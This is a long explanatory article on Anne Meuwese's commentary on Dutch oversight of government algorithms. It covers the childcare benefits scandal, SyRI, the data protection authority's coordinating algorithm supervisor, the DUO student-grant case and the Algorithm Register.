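# Anne Meuwese on the Dutch algorithm supervisor and the Algorithm Register

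## The call for an algorithm watchdog and Meuwese's first views, 2020 to 2022

Dutch public authorities use algorithms to award student grants, issue speeding fines and pick benefit claims for extra checks. Some apply rules that people wrote, while others find patterns in data. Since about 2020, Dutch politicians and lawyers have argued over who outside the authorities should supervise these algorithms. In January 2023 the government gave that task to the national data protection authority. There is also a public website, the Algorithm Register, where public bodies describe algorithms they use. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires national supervisors for AI systems.

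Anne Meuwese has commented on these plans from the start. She is an administrative lawyer who studies how public authorities make decisions and how citizens can contest them. She took her doctorate at Leiden in 2008 with a thesis on impact assessment in EU lawmaking. According to her Leiden University staff page, *Anne Meuwese*, she worked at Tilburg University from 2010 to 2020 and became professor of European and Comparative Public Law there in 2013. She started at Leiden on 1 November 2020, according to the university's *Anne Meuwese on use of AI by public authorities*, and holds the chair in Public Law and Governance of Artificial Intelligence. In her first years there, she wrote a handful of short blogs and one longer survey article on outside control.

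### The benefits scandal, SyRI and the data protection authority

Two affairs put the subject on the political agenda, the larger being the childcare benefits scandal. The Dutch state pays part of the cost of formal childcare, and a branch of the tax authority pays out and reclaims the money. The tax authority wrongly treated many parents as fraudsters, partly through automated risk selection. It also read the law so strictly that a parent could lose the whole allowance over a small mistake. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

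By then the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch data protection authority, had investigated one part of it. The AP is an independent public body that enforces the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It can open an investigation on its own initiative, demand information and access to systems, order an organisation to change or stop its use of personal data, and impose fines, including on public authorities. Its 2020 report examined how the benefits office, which served about 583,000 households, had used applicants' nationality. The AP concluded that, among other things, the office had kept the second nationality of Dutch citizens on file without any legal basis, at least from January 2016 to June 2020. The government apologised. In its letter to the lower house, the Tweede Kamer (2020), it also passed on the AP's warning that processing personal data can discriminate even where nobody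 intends it. The AP traced the investigation back to a tip in April 2017, more than three years before the report.

The other affair concerned SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie. Municipalities and agencies for benefits, tax and immigration could ask to use it for a joint project. The system then linked their data about citizens, ran them through a risk model with fixed indicators and flagged possible cases of fraud. Several civil society groups and two individuals sued the state, and the Hague District Court ruled in their favour on 5 February 2020. According to the court's own summary, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, the use of SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable", so the law behind it did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and the right to private life in Article 8 of the Convention. Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken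 (2021), in *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights*, count it among the first cases in which a court stopped a welfare authority's automated system on Article 8 grounds.

Meuwese was more reserved. In *Regulating algorithmic decision-making one case at the time* (2020), a case note from her last year at Tilburg, she called the link between privacy and data-based surveillance an important step, and the judgment a wake-up call for the Dutch legislator. Neither chamber of parliament had debated the substance, although the Council of State, which advises on bills, had warned them. But she wrote that the judgment "merely sets the stage for the next judicial battle". The court had explained only why SyRI in its existing form fell short, not what a lawful system would look like, and it left room for a new statutory basis. The government also gave up little by not appealing. Only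 a handful of municipalities used SyRI, new requests had dried up, and a newspaper had reported that the system had yet to uncover any fraud. An appeal might even have produced stricter limits.

The note also touches on a practical weakness of control by judges. SyRI produced no formal decision that anyone could challenge in an administrative court, so the claimants had to take the risk of going to a civil court. They won without learning how the risk models worked. According to ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comite voor Mensenrechten et al. v. Netherlands*, the court declined to order the state to disclose the models from specific projects.

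### What the parties promised in 2021

On 15 January 2021 the cabinet answered the parliamentary inquiry into the benefits scandal by promising more openness and more attention to individual circumstances. Meuwese (2021) responded in *Nooit meer een ‘schending van de rechtsstaat?’* by listing seven pitfalls, two of which explain much of her later position. One is expecting too much of human judgment, since officials can only help a family in trouble once they know about the case. The other is expecting too little of algorithms, which can also pick up signs of discrimination and help predict which cases need special treatment. For that reason, she wrote, it would be a mistake to cut back on automated decision-making, even though it was one of the bogeymen of the scandal.

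A few weeks later, Meuwese reviewed the party programmes for the March 2021 election in *Wat zeggen de verkiezingsprogramma's 2021 over algoritmische besluitvorming?* (2021). She found that most parties wanted stronger control of government algorithms and that three proposed a watchdog: the social-liberal D66, the Christian-social ChristenUnie and the conservative-liberal VVD. D66 and ChristenUnie said the watchdog could be part of the AP, which ChristenUnie wanted to turn into a broader supervisor for "digital safety". The VVD instead wanted a new body to monitor the transparency of algorithms in the public and private sectors and intervene only "in the extreme case", when someone violated existing rights, for instance through unequal treatment.

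Meuwese responded to that last condition. The same VVD programme asked for an exception to privacy law so that public bodies and private parties could draw up and share blacklists of fraudsters. A watchdog that intervenes only in extreme cases would leave plenty of room for such lists, and she wondered what lessons, if any, the party was prepared to draw from the scandal.

Meuwese did not take a position on the watchdog itself or on placing it at the AP. She thought the problem was becoming clearer but the solution was "far from evident". The Christian democratic CDA wanted to rely on legal protection, through a right to see the data and algorithms that the government uses and easier review of them. Meuwese replied that Dutch courts had taken important steps but could not do this alone. Two other parties, GroenLinks and the Partij voor de Dieren (an animal-rights party), wanted checks for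 discrimination. GroenLinks did not say how these would work, and the Partij voor de Dieren did not say whether a judge, an independent supervisor or the government itself should carry them out.

She also objected more generally to detailed promises. Dutch coalition agreements often fix the solution to a problem in advance, which leaves the ministry little room to rethink it when writing the law, and party programmes are the starting point for negotiating those agreements. She therefore preferred principles and directions, at least where the evidence did not clearly favour one solution. Her main example of a premature solution was a flat ban on "black box" algorithms, which the Partij voor de Dieren had proposed. It is hard to tell whether she also considered the watchdog premature. She advised working step by step towards good regulation, and a supervisor could be one of those steps.

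Later that spring, she and the administrative lawyer Johan Wolswinkel examined the European Commission's first proposal for an AI Act in *De Europese AI-verordening* (2021). They argued that enforcement would be hard whoever did it, because the people legally responsible within an organisation often cannot see which technologies it uses or what they do. They thought the litmus test for the proposal was whether it would protect citizens better against another SyRI or another benefits scandal.

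### Why the trouble starts before the decision

Meuwese (2022) gave her fullest account from this period in *Artificiële intelligentie en bestuursrecht*, published that February in a Dutch journal of administrative law. She began with how little was known about the government's use of AI. The research organisation TNO had counted 165 AI applications in Dutch government in 2021, twice as many as in 2019, but other counts produced quite different results. Definitions varied, and usually only IT departments knew about the algorithms.

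TNO's overview showed that almost all of the systems helped to prepare decisions. The algorithms that took decisions themselves, such as those for student finance and speeding fines, were simple rule-based programs that hardly deserved the name AI. Meuwese thought that leaving the last word to a human gave false reassurance, which was partly to blame for the problem. Because the preparatory phase seems safe, authorities feel free to use data-driven tools there that are prone to bias, as they did with SyRI. Reports on the benefits scandal also showed that officials quite often skipped the human step.

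The law also gives municipalities and agencies more freedom in how they prepare a decision than in the decision itself. A statute that sets out who is entitled to an allowance will seldom specify which applications should be checked more closely. Data analysis therefore has more room to influence the outcome during preparation, where, as Meuwese put it, the possible legal brakes are further away.

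Her example is the nationality field. The benefits office had itself chosen nationality as a criterion for selecting risky applications. The screens on which its staff worked then made matters worse. They had several fields for nationality, which people had filled in inconsistently, and the first field was sometimes empty. So officials got into the habit of requesting all the fields at once, and in some cases this meant that they called up a person's second nationality. The office improved the system in 2015, but many users did not immediately change their standard query. (Meuwese took these details from the inaugural lecture of her Leiden colleague Bram Klievink.)

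Parents would have struggled to challenge this practice. The letter they received would contain a decision about money and perhaps a request for documents, but it would not mention a risk criterion, let alone a search habit. Dutch law normally gives people six weeks to object to a decision, and Meuwese observed that nobody can object in that time to an injustice they do not know about. Even a parent who went to court would have put only one decision before the judge, while the selection practice behind it continued for everyone else. Meuwese added that this leeway did not make the practice lawful. She was concerned that such errors in the interaction between staff and software are so hard to discover.

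Meuwese was not optimistic that data protection law would solve the problem, even though it applies to the use of personal data at any stage. She wrote that its norms were well known to have too little effect within administrative law, citing other scholars rather than arguing the point herself. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a machine takes alone and that seriously affect a person. In her view, the Dutch legislator had considerably diluted this article by using an option in the GDPR to create a general exception for automated decisions that involve no profiling. Although she did not spell this out, the article will also miss most tools if most of them only prepare decisions, because it covers only decisions made without human involvement.

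Meuwese did not discuss in the article where a supervisor should sit, so any implication for the AP is inference. One argument for the AP is that its powers reach the phase that worried her. It could investigate the nationality data without waiting for a parent to bring a case, and look at the whole practice at once. However, the GDPR does not cover some questions that an administrative lawyer would ask, such as whether the selection rule matches the statute and whether the authority can give proper reasons for the outcome. Some government software also affects people's rights without using much personal data. A supervisor within the AP that applied only the GDPR would probably have the same weak connection with administrative law that Meuwese described. On balance, her analysis seems to support a supervisor with the AP's access to systems and a wider set of norms than the AP had in 2022.

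Meuwese suggested that authorities could use algorithms to check algorithms, for instance by reconstructing from past cases which factors had really determined the outcome, or by searching for patterns of discrimination that nobody had thought of in advance. She had no ready answer on whether authorities should have to publish the results. Openness matters, but such checks can expose the habits of individual officials, and staff may learn less from them if the results are public. She suggested limited publication as a possible solution, and admitted that regular use of such checks was still a long way off.

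### Four responses, and no agreed model

In December 2021 the new coalition promised an algorithm supervisor. In May 2022 Meuwese spoke at the farewell symposium for Ernst Hirsch Ballin, a constitutional scholar at Tilburg, and turned her talk into a blog post. The post, *De Constitutionalist en de puzzel van algoritmische besluitvorming* (2022), says that a constitutional lawyer can respond to algorithmic decision-making in four ways. The lawyer can ignore it, ban it, regulate it, or turn it to the citizen's advantage.

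Few lawyers still ignored the issue outright, but Meuwese saw a lot of what she called "ignoring light", the assumption that the principles of the democratic rule of law are enough to keep algorithms in check. She accepted that these principles have normative force but doubted their regulating force, meaning whether they change what officials and programmers do. Her test case was AERIUS, a line of judgments about software for nitrogen emissions, in which the highest administrative court had required authorities to disclose the choices and data behind automated decisions. She considered this a successful translation of principle into rules, but questioned whether the rules reached the stage before the decision. She also warned that an injustice is harder to put right once it is deep in an IT system.

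Meuwese saw a place for some bans, and the Commission's proposal contained several, including one on social scoring by governments. But she thought a broad ban would hamper data science and be difficult to enforce. She also questioned whether citizens would be better off under a ban for government alone, which would leave private companies with far stronger technology than the state. She clearly most enjoyed the idea of turning AI around, so that citizens, researchers and organisations could use it to analyse government data themselves. Spain was experimenting with systems that detect corruption, and a commercial service could already predict whether an objection to a traffic fine was worth making. She called this techno-optimism, but also techno-realism, because large parts of administrative law can no longer function without automation.

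The sensible answer was to regulate, combined with some bans and some turning around. Meuwese noted that the Dutch emphasis at that point was on soft law, such as a human rights impact assessment for algorithms and registers that might become compulsory, and on rolling out specialised supervision. She mentioned that supervision in half a sentence, without praise or criticism, and did not say who should carry it out.

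She was more interested in which regulatory model fits. The Commission had chosen product safety. Others had suggested a model like that for food safety, rules for a "digital living environment" by analogy with the physical one, or something like the government's system of accounting for public money. The choice affects the design of a supervisor, although she did not discuss this. Under a product safety model, the supervisor mainly checks whether a system met the requirements when it came on the market. A food inspector visits kitchens unannounced, and an auditor checks a yearly account against the books. A data protection authority does not work exactly like any of these. Meuwese did not choose between the models, and she left open the possibility that no analogy works and that lawyers would have to devise a new model themselves.

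## The supervisor inside the data protection authority, from 2023

In the coalition agreement of 15 December 2021, the new government parties promised checks on algorithms for transparency, discrimination and arbitrariness, with an "algorithm supervisor" to oversee them. The budget annex allocated the AP 1 million euros for this in 2023, 2 million in 2024, 3 million in 2025 and 3.6 million a year from 2026. The parties had therefore decided where to place the supervisor before anyone had worked out what it would do. Early in 2021, Meuwese had criticised this practice in Dutch coalition agreements.

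The Interior Ministry, which coordinates digital policy, was responsible for working out the supervisor's task. During 2022 it consulted the AP and other regulators, held four sessions with experts, and hired a consultancy, Privacy Company, to write scenarios. The consultancy's advisers delivered these on 5 December in *Inrichting algoritmetoezicht* (Nas and Ouburg, 2022). State Secretary Alexandra van Huffelen presented the final design to the lower house on 22 December in *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2022). The supervisor started work on 1 January 2023.

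### What one million euros could buy

Nas and Ouburg calculated very roughly that the first year's budget would pay for 6.5 full-time posts. They also counted at least 22 existing regulators that already dealt with algorithms in some way. They advised spending the money mainly on helping those regulators, and warned that this would not visibly improve oversight in the first year.

Nas and Ouburg described four scenarios for 2023, in rising order of ambition. In the simplest, the supervisor would help other regulators cooperate. The others were a desk for questions and complaints, training for regulators' staff, and a public website with a database of Dutch cases. Only the desk and the website would have made much difference to ordinary people. Nas and Ouburg thought a desk would make it easier for people to get justice, and a website would show them which regulator dealt with what.

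The experts the ministry consulted preferred the simplest scenario. They feared that another complaints desk would add to what they called a "jungle" of desks, and they saw little point in an expensive new database. This was probably reasonable, because a complaints desk only helps people who know they have something to complain about. As the experts observed, and Meuwese before them, citizens see an outcome but not the algorithm behind it. But the resulting supervisor worked almost entirely for other regulators.

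### The mandate

The ministry and the AP agreed on three goals. The AP would identify risks that cut across sectors, improve cooperation between regulators, and help them explain the existing rules together. A new unit of the AP, the Department for the Coordination of Algorithmic Oversight (DCA), carries out these tasks.

For the first goal, the DCA gathers signals from regulators, interest groups and researchers, looks for patterns in them and publishes the results. A regulator can then investigate under its own powers, alone or with others, and ministries can use the findings when they make policy. The third goal is to explain rules, not to make new ones. For example, the DCA can bring together two regulators' interpretations of a rule, or give practical advice to small municipalities and start-ups. The experts had shown much less interest in having regulators draw up joint guidelines.

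The supervisor's best-known product is a regular report on risks. In the *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024), the AP described organisations that had rushed out new AI systems and then had to repair or withdraw them. It also listed older kinds of AI that Dutch organisations were still exploring, including camera analysis of behaviour, staff management, risk selection in the social domain and advice on the right level of schooling for a child. Risk selection in the social domain is the kind of use that caused the benefits scandal. Such a report can help a regulator decide where to look, but it does not establish whether a particular municipality is breaking the law.

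The DCA's mandate also covers companies, although Nas and Ouburg traced the supervisor directly to public anger over the benefits scandal and emphasised government bodies. Van Huffelen wrote that the challenge was broader than oversight of the government. At Nas and Ouburg's rate, even the full 3.6 million euros would pay for only about 23 posts, which is few people to cover every sector of the economy. Government algorithms may therefore get less attention than the coalition intended.

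Meuwese does not seem to have devoted a publication to the new supervisor. Leiden University lists her election blog of 9 November 2023 on digitalisation, AI and algorithmic decision-making, whose title is a question about who is sticking their neck out. She has no known verdict on the supervisor's mandate, powers or independence, so the criticism below comes from politicians and organisations. Any connection to her earlier work is an inference.

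### A supervisor without powers of its own

The DCA received no new powers. It cannot demand access to an algorithm, order an authority to stop using one or impose a fine. Van Huffelen started from the position that the existing regulators and their powers would remain unchanged, and the supervisor would strengthen them with knowledge and analysis.

The AP kept its powers under the GDPR, and from 2023 the Justice Ministry gave it an extra 2.61 million euros a year to enforce the GDPR where algorithms use personal data. In the first year, this was more than two and a half times the algorithm supervisor's budget. Anyone who looks only at the DCA will therefore underestimate what the AP could do about algorithms in 2023.

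The ministry left new powers for the DCA until later and planned to explore legislation during 2023. It suggested several possible tasks for the supervisor, such as checking whether authorities had carried out a human rights assessment or filled in the Algorithm Register. Neither was compulsory yet, so both checks would require a new legal duty. The ministry also wanted to build on the AI Act, which was still under negotiation in Brussels.

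Members of parliament pointed out the gap on 15 February 2023, six weeks after the supervisor had started, in a debate recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2023). Stephan van Baarle of DENK, a party that campaigns against discrimination, welcomed the supervisor but called it "a supervisor that does not supervise". He wanted people who would walk into organisations, have them open their drawers and computers, and check what they were doing. Slootweg, of the Christian democrats, suggested that it was perhaps more of a centre of expertise.

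Renske Leijten of the Socialist Party agreed with that description and argued that if parliament was still exploring what it wanted, it was too early to choose the AP. She suggested that the Court of Audit, which checks how the government spends public money, might be a more logical supervisor because it already looked inside algorithms. It had published a review of nine of them in May 2022. She also warned that the choice would be hard to reverse. She recalled that three years earlier parliament had said the organisation that compensates victims of the benefits scandal deserved a chance because so much energy had gone into it, and that the same argument was now being used against changing course.

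Slootweg preferred to start with the AP and give the supervisor as many "teeth" as possible, rather than spend energy on where to place it. He also asked whether a supervisor can work at all before the legislator has laid down in law what algorithms may be used for, which may be the harder problem. Without such rules, the supervisor can only judge afterwards whether an authority has translated a law into software correctly.

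In the terms of Meuwese's May 2022 talk, Van Baarle asked for something like food inspection, and Leijten for something like the audit of public accounts. The government had chosen neither, and its coordinator did not much resemble any of the models on Meuwese's list.

The digital rights group Bits of Freedom had a similar complaint. Before the 2021 election, it had campaigned with Amnesty and others for a supervisor, and nine parties had signed their pact. In *The secret services’ reign of confusion, rogue mayors, racist tech* (2023), written for the European network EDRi, it was pleased that the plans were becoming reality. But it was wary of how the AP interpreted the role, and expressed that doubt in the heading "Who does the algorithm supervisor serve?" The AP was going to identify risks, share knowledge and improve cooperation.

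The government had an answer to some of this. In 2019, the consultancy Hooghiemstra & Partners had concluded that regulators had no legal gaps in their powers over government algorithms, because whoever oversees an authority's work can also examine the algorithms it uses to do that work. It had therefore advised against a separate supervisor for the time being. Van Huffelen also pointed out that the AP could already impose fines when an algorithm processed personal data unlawfully. On this view, regulators had the powers they needed but lacked knowledge and coordination.

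This argument is better than the critics allowed, but it is incomplete. The AP had the powers to investigate the benefits office, yet took more than three years from the first tip to its report. More legal powers would not obviously have made that faster. A regulator can also have the power to examine an algorithm but no clear rule to apply to it. Meuwese had argued that the law leaves authorities a lot of freedom in preparing their decisions. If she was right, a study that counts regulators' powers will miss part of the problem, and so will a supervisor whose main legal task is to explain existing rules.

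Van Huffelen had promised during the February debate to look at whether the AP could push decisions through on algorithms, and she returned to the question in a letter to the Tweede Kamer (2023) on 24 May. For 2024 the ministry kept the three original goals and, according to a later letter to the Tweede Kamer, added activities to deepen them. After two Senate committees discussed the AP's report on algorithm risks in November 2023, senators asked the government what mandate the DCA had for monitoring. The Eerste Kamer (2024) received a reply the following April.

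Outside parliament, the demand for a proper supervisor hardly changed. Waag's *Digitale stembusakkoord 2023 ondertekend* (2023), a pact for the general election that November, called for an algorithm supervisor with "fitting powers" and a fitting budget to fight discrimination. The DCA had already been working for ten months, but the pact was worded as if no such supervisor existed.

### Who gives the orders

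The AP has its own legal personality, and EU law forbids it to take instructions from anyone, including ministers, when it enforces the GDPR. But for the algorithm supervisor's task, which does not come from the GDPR, the Interior Ministry acts as the client and the AP carries out the work. The money comes through the Justice Ministry's budget, and the Minister for Legal Protection at that ministry was responsible for overseeing how the AP used it.

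This is a little uncomfortable, because the Interior Ministry has a stake in the subject. It was building the Algorithm Register and writing a framework explaining which rules applied to authorities' algorithms, and the supervisor might later have to check whether authorities followed both. A ministry that commissions the supervisor's work could steer it away from awkward questions by choosing other priorities, without changing any of its findings.

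The set-up documents contain no evidence that this happened. The ministry promised that the supervisor would publish its strategy and account for its results in the AP's annual report. The AP also had considerable influence over its own assignment. It mapped out the options at the ministry's request and commented several times on the draft by Nas and Ouburg, whose lead author had worked at the AP for twelve years. If anything, the ministry and the AP were close to each other, which may help explain why the outcome suited the existing regulators so well.

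A law could have given the new task the same protection as the AP's GDPR work. Without one, the supervisor's independence depended mostly on the AP's general status and the ministry's restraint. Leijten's alternative, moving the task to the Court of Audit, would have made the supervisor more independent, since the Court has its own constitutional position. But the Court cannot impose fines either, so the move would not have satisfied Van Baarle.

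### One regulator among many

Regulators had been meeting about AI in an informal working group since 2020, before the DCA existed. Four of them also had a joint platform for digital matters: the AP, the consumer and competition authority ACM, the financial markets authority AFM and the media regulator. Van Huffelen reported to the Tweede Kamer that she had met these four on 27 March 2023, along with the central bank, the human rights institute and the inspectorate for digital infrastructure.

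The case for leaving algorithms to all these bodies is that an algorithm's effect depends on where it is used. The health inspectorate knows what a wrong prediction means for a patient, and the AFM understands trading software. Many of the experts told the ministry that algorithms and AI could not have a single supervisor. The DCA would instead look for what the separate regulators could not see from their own sectors, such as the same flawed method of risk selection being used in benefits, education and tax.

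The AP has no authority over the other regulators, though. If the DCA finds a risk in schools and the education inspectorate has other priorities, the DCA can publish its finding and tell the ministry, but it cannot make the inspectorate act. The GroenLinks MP Bouchallikh had this in mind in the February debate when she asked what the "escalation ladder" looked like and how the government would ensure that the supervisor had the last word, which the design did not give it. The AP later defined its role in equally modest terms in *Democratische beheersing van algoritmes en AI* (2025), a paper for the senate, calling itself a coordinating supervisor for situations in which other regulators also have a role and a responsibility.

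### What the DUO case adds

The case of DUO, the agency that pays student grants, shows the difference between enforcing and coordinating most clearly. Students who live away from their parents receive a higher grant, and DUO checked whether the students receiving it really lived away from home. It chose whom to check with an algorithm that scored students on their type of education, their age and the distance between their address and their parents'. In November 2024 the AP concluded that this selection was discriminatory and therefore unlawful, because DUO had no good justification for treating students differently on these grounds.

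This was ordinary GDPR enforcement. The GDPR requires organisations to process personal data lawfully and fairly, and a discriminatory selection is neither lawful nor fair. The AP could examine the whole method, including its effect on students who had never complained. The selection belongs to the preparatory phase that worried Meuwese, and the AP could reach it with powers it had held since well before 2023. The case supports the government's claim that the existing powers were useful, but it also supports the critics, because the AP did not need an algorithm supervisor to make the finding.

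Coordination could help after a judgment about DUO, which binds only DUO, because many other authorities select people for checks in a similar way. The DCA can warn them, alert regulators in other sectors and explain which selection criteria need a justification. Each authority then decides whether to change anything, unless someone enforces the rules.

Meuwese has worked on the same problem from the authorities' side. Prompted by cases such as DUO, she and her Leiden colleague Fatma Çapkurt studied how public bodies can use profiling responsibly. Universiteit Leiden's *Tools for public authorities to be more transparent about algorithmic profiling* (2025) reports their finding that authorities tell citizens about profiling too little, too late or not at all. They developed three practical tools to help authorities recognise profiling, use it properly and explain it. This is close to the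 guidance that the DCA is supposed to encourage, and the finding suggests that such guidance was still much needed two and a half years after the supervisor started. Informing citizens is the authorities' own responsibility, so the finding is not a judgment on the DCA.

### Less money for the AP

By 2026 the supervisor's budget was due to reach its permanent level of 3.6 million euros, and the AP was still publishing warnings about new uses of algorithms. In October it pointed to possible risks at debt collection agencies, which were increasingly using algorithms and AI (Nieuws.nl, *AP ziet mogelijke risico's bij inzet van AI door incassobureaus*, 2026). People in debt are an obvious concern, and the example also shows that the supervisor's work had moved well beyond government.

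*Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht* (Monterie, 2026) reports that the national budget presented in September 2026 gives the AP 56.8 million euros for 2027, 3.1 million less than in 2026. The cut is almost as large as the yearly sum that the coalition had set aside for the algorithm supervisor. If the AP protects the DCA from the cut, it will have to save elsewhere, possibly on the GDPR investigators who can order an authority to stop.

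## The Algorithm Register and Meuwese's proposal for a better one

Meuwese has said very little about the supervisor, but she has criticised the Algorithm Register and described what she would like instead. The Interior Ministry launched the register in December 2022, a few weeks before the supervisor started work, and opened it to ministries, agencies, municipalities and other public bodies.

### What the register contained in 2023

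The register grew slowly at first. In a debate on 28 March 2023, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid*, the VVD member Rahimi counted 109 entries and welcomed the weekly increase. Van Baarle complained that ministries had supplied 86 algorithms to the Court of Audit for its review, but only 28 were in the register. By 5 July there were 123 entries. Some bodies, such as the employee insurance agency UWV and the city of Amsterdam, also kept their own registers.

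An entry is a form that the public body fills in itself. Dekker-Abdulaziz, Azarkan and Van Huffelen (2023), in *Vragen van de leden Dekker-Abdulaziz (D66) en Azarkan (DENK)*, a set of questions from two MPs with the state secretary's answers, explain that it should say what the algorithm is for, why and how the body uses it, and which data about citizens and businesses go into it. The form also had a field for how the algorithm works technically and room for a link to the source code. The MPs asked whether the register should show, for example, that nationality plays a role when the Foreign Ministry estimates the risk of a visa application. Van Huffelen agreed that it should show such data and pointed to the field for them, but many bodies had left fields empty.

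The register was not binding, as Leijten noted in her motion in the March debate, so nobody had to publish anything in it. Her motion also noted that it exempted algorithms for law enforcement, where mistakes can have serious consequences. She wanted to end the exemption. It still applied in April 2024, when the D66 member Van der Werf told the Tweede Kamer that leaving out algorithms for fighting crime was "not illogical" but created a tension.

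Van Huffelen wanted to wait for the AI Act before making registration compulsory, so that authorities would not face one set of duties after another, but Van Baarle wanted a duty by the end of 2023, regardless of what the EU decided. In the meantime, the government aimed to have every algorithm that met the definition of high-risk AI in the register in 2025. When the MPs asked how many high-risk algorithms central government used, Van Huffelen replied that there was no overview yet and that the register would have to provide one.

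### Why a list of algorithms is not enough

Meuwese gave her inaugural lecture at Leiden on 7 July 2023, less than three weeks after the public broadcaster NOS ran a critical story about the register. Meuwese (2023) began *Alles wat je altijd al had willen weten over overheidsbesluitvorming* with citizens who put up cameras near the Tata Steel works because they did not trust the government to enforce the emission rules. Cameras would not help someone who doubts whether the tax authority itself obeys the law, because the authority produces millions of individual decisions, sent to as many letterboxes, rather than brown smoke.

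Such a person wants to know whether the authority treated them fairly. To argue that it did not, they need to know which moments and factors decided their case, and often even a professional cannot tell. Two weeks before the lecture, a group of reformers had presented the interior minister with a charter in which the government would promise citizens all the information about its decision-making "that is important to you". Meuwese asked who decides what is important, since the authority may leave out what the citizen needs, and a citizen who has to ask must already know what to ask for.

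Algorithms make this harder because they create what Meuwese called shadow rules. Suppose that an authority treats people with a purple trailer differently. This seemingly innocent characteristic may be a proxy for something more sensitive, such as origin. With some algorithms, the characteristics that determine a person's score also keep changing and are difficult to extract from the system. The score often influences the official who receives it too strongly. So the decisive piece of code, data point or signal may lie far from the formal decision, both legally and in time. This extends her 2022 argument about the preparation of decisions, which concerned what citizens can contest, to what they can find out.

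Well-meant reforms can make matters even less clear. Some authorities now use data to tell people about benefits they have not claimed. Others analyse an application before granting it, to avoid having to accuse the applicant of fraud later. Meuwese thought this was progress, but asked where service ends and enforcement begins.

Meuwese said that people could really only find an algorithm in the register if they already knew that it existed and exactly what it was called, and often not even then. The larger problem is that even with perfect search and every field filled in, people would find only a description of the tool that is the same for everyone, while a citizen wants to know what happened in a particular case.

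### What Meuwese would build instead

Her first improvement was a better search function. Search technology had advanced so much that she saw no reason to give citizens a mediocre one, and she added that improving it did not necessarily require ChatGPT.

She also wanted a less static register, in which authorities would regularly report how each algorithm performs, though perhaps not in real time. This depends on authorities examining themselves first. She argued that they should focus less on citizens and more on correcting their own practices, using data analysis to look for signs of bias in both their digital and their paper procedures. They could also study who succeeds in invoking a hardship clause, which allows an authority to depart from a rule when applying it would be too harsh.

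The most ambitious part of Meuwese's proposal builds on Mariëtte Lokin's argument for personalised information about algorithms. Citizens would log in to a secure personal environment, see what happens to their own data and follow links to the register. They could then see which factors might prove decisive while the procedure was still running. The Netherlands already has a personal government website, MijnOverheid, where people can see which information authorities hold about them. Meuwese thought that logging in there would probably tell people little new about how the authorities were treating them.

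If the register had existed in 2014, a student whom DUO selected for a check that year could have learned from a complete entry that DUO scored students on their type of education, age and distance from their parents' address. But she would first have had to suspect that DUO used an algorithm and find the entry, and she still would not have known whether the algorithm had selected her. In Meuwese's version, her own page would show that DUO had used these three facts about her to select her, and would link to the results of the method.

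*Memorie van toelichting*, the explanatory memorandum to Six Dijkstra and Kathmann's bill on testing algorithms, gives figures that could have appeared there. In 2014 DUO found misuse in 38.9% of the cases it checked through its selection process, against 3.6% in a random sample. The random samples showed no statistical link between misuse and either education level or age. Yet students at the two lowest levels of vocational education received higher risk scores, and 63.3% of them had a non-European migration background, compared with 13.2% of university students. Seeing only the two misuse rates, the student would probably conclude that the method worked very well.

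The last figures came from an independent investigation years later, for which Statistics Netherlands supplied data on the students' backgrounds. The usefulness of a performance report therefore depends on what the authority chooses to measure, and a report limited to hit rates could have made a discriminatory method look better. This is why Meuwese's demand that authorities look for bias themselves is essential to her proposal.

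She admitted that the personal environment would take an enormous investment and that information overload would remain a risk, although carefully developed AI could help people interpret what they found. She also worried that people might be afraid to ask. Farmers could fill in a quick online scan to see whether they qualified for a scheme for the largest nitrogen polluters, but many did not dare because they feared the government would later use their answers against them. A personal page that shows how much an authority knows could easily have the same effect. Meuwese thought only good conduct by authorities could overcome this fear, such as an honest account of what they had learned from examining their own algorithms.

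She did not discuss manipulation, which is the authorities' main argument for withholding details. In November 2025 the government told the Tweede Kamer that some algorithms could not appear in the register, or could appear only without the risk indicators that people could exploit. The authority then has to be able to justify the exception. Leaving out the indicators is a serious problem for the personal environment, which should show people the very indicators that made them a target. Revealing them after the check would partly solve this, though people could still pass them on to others.

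Meuwese also had a plan that did not depend on the government publishing more. If she could find the money, she wanted to ask students to upload their letters from DUO, with privacy guarantees, so that researchers could search them for patterns by computer. She was curious whether people who do not trust the government with their data would trust researchers.

### From the register to the right to an explanation

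A register informs the general public, while the General Administrative Law Act (Awb) governs what an authority owes the individual it is dealing with. In the lecture, Meuwese cited the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which had written that the existing duties to be transparent and give reasons were already extensive. She thought a separate provision in the Awb could still be an important signal. But she objected that it would again be about explaining how an algorithm had affected a formal decision, whereas the personal environment was supposed to start earlier.

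Her reservation is well founded. *Netherlands* (Verboeket and Van den Brink, 2026), an overview of Dutch law on automated decisions, explains that authorities must disclose on their own initiative the choices, data and assumptions behind such a decision. They do not always have to disclose the underlying dataset, but must make it available to someone who needs it for an appeal. That person should specify, where possible, which data they want, which again requires knowing what to ask for. The use of an algorithm is not in itself a "decision" under the Awb, so anyone who objects to the selection method itself must go to a civil court, as the opponents of SyRI did.

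Parliament had asked for more. In the March 2023 debate, Slootweg proposed that the government consider extending the Awb to strengthen people's position when algorithms contribute to mistakes. The house unanimously adopted another of his motions, which gave all public bodies two years to tell people which personal data and algorithms they use in making decisions. The government was working on a bill to strengthen the safeguards in the Awb, but progress on algorithms was slow. In July 2025 the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties was still reporting the results of a public consultation on a discussion paper.

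By then the two years had passed, and Meuwese and Çapkurt's 2025 study found poor information about profiling, which suggests that authorities had not done what parliament asked. According to Universiteit Leiden, one of the study's three products is an article in the law journal *Nederlands Juristenblad* on Article 22 of the GDPR and its limits on fully automated decisions. The article discusses the Schufa case, about a German company that calculates credit scores. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if, for example, a bank almost always refuses credit when the score is too low.

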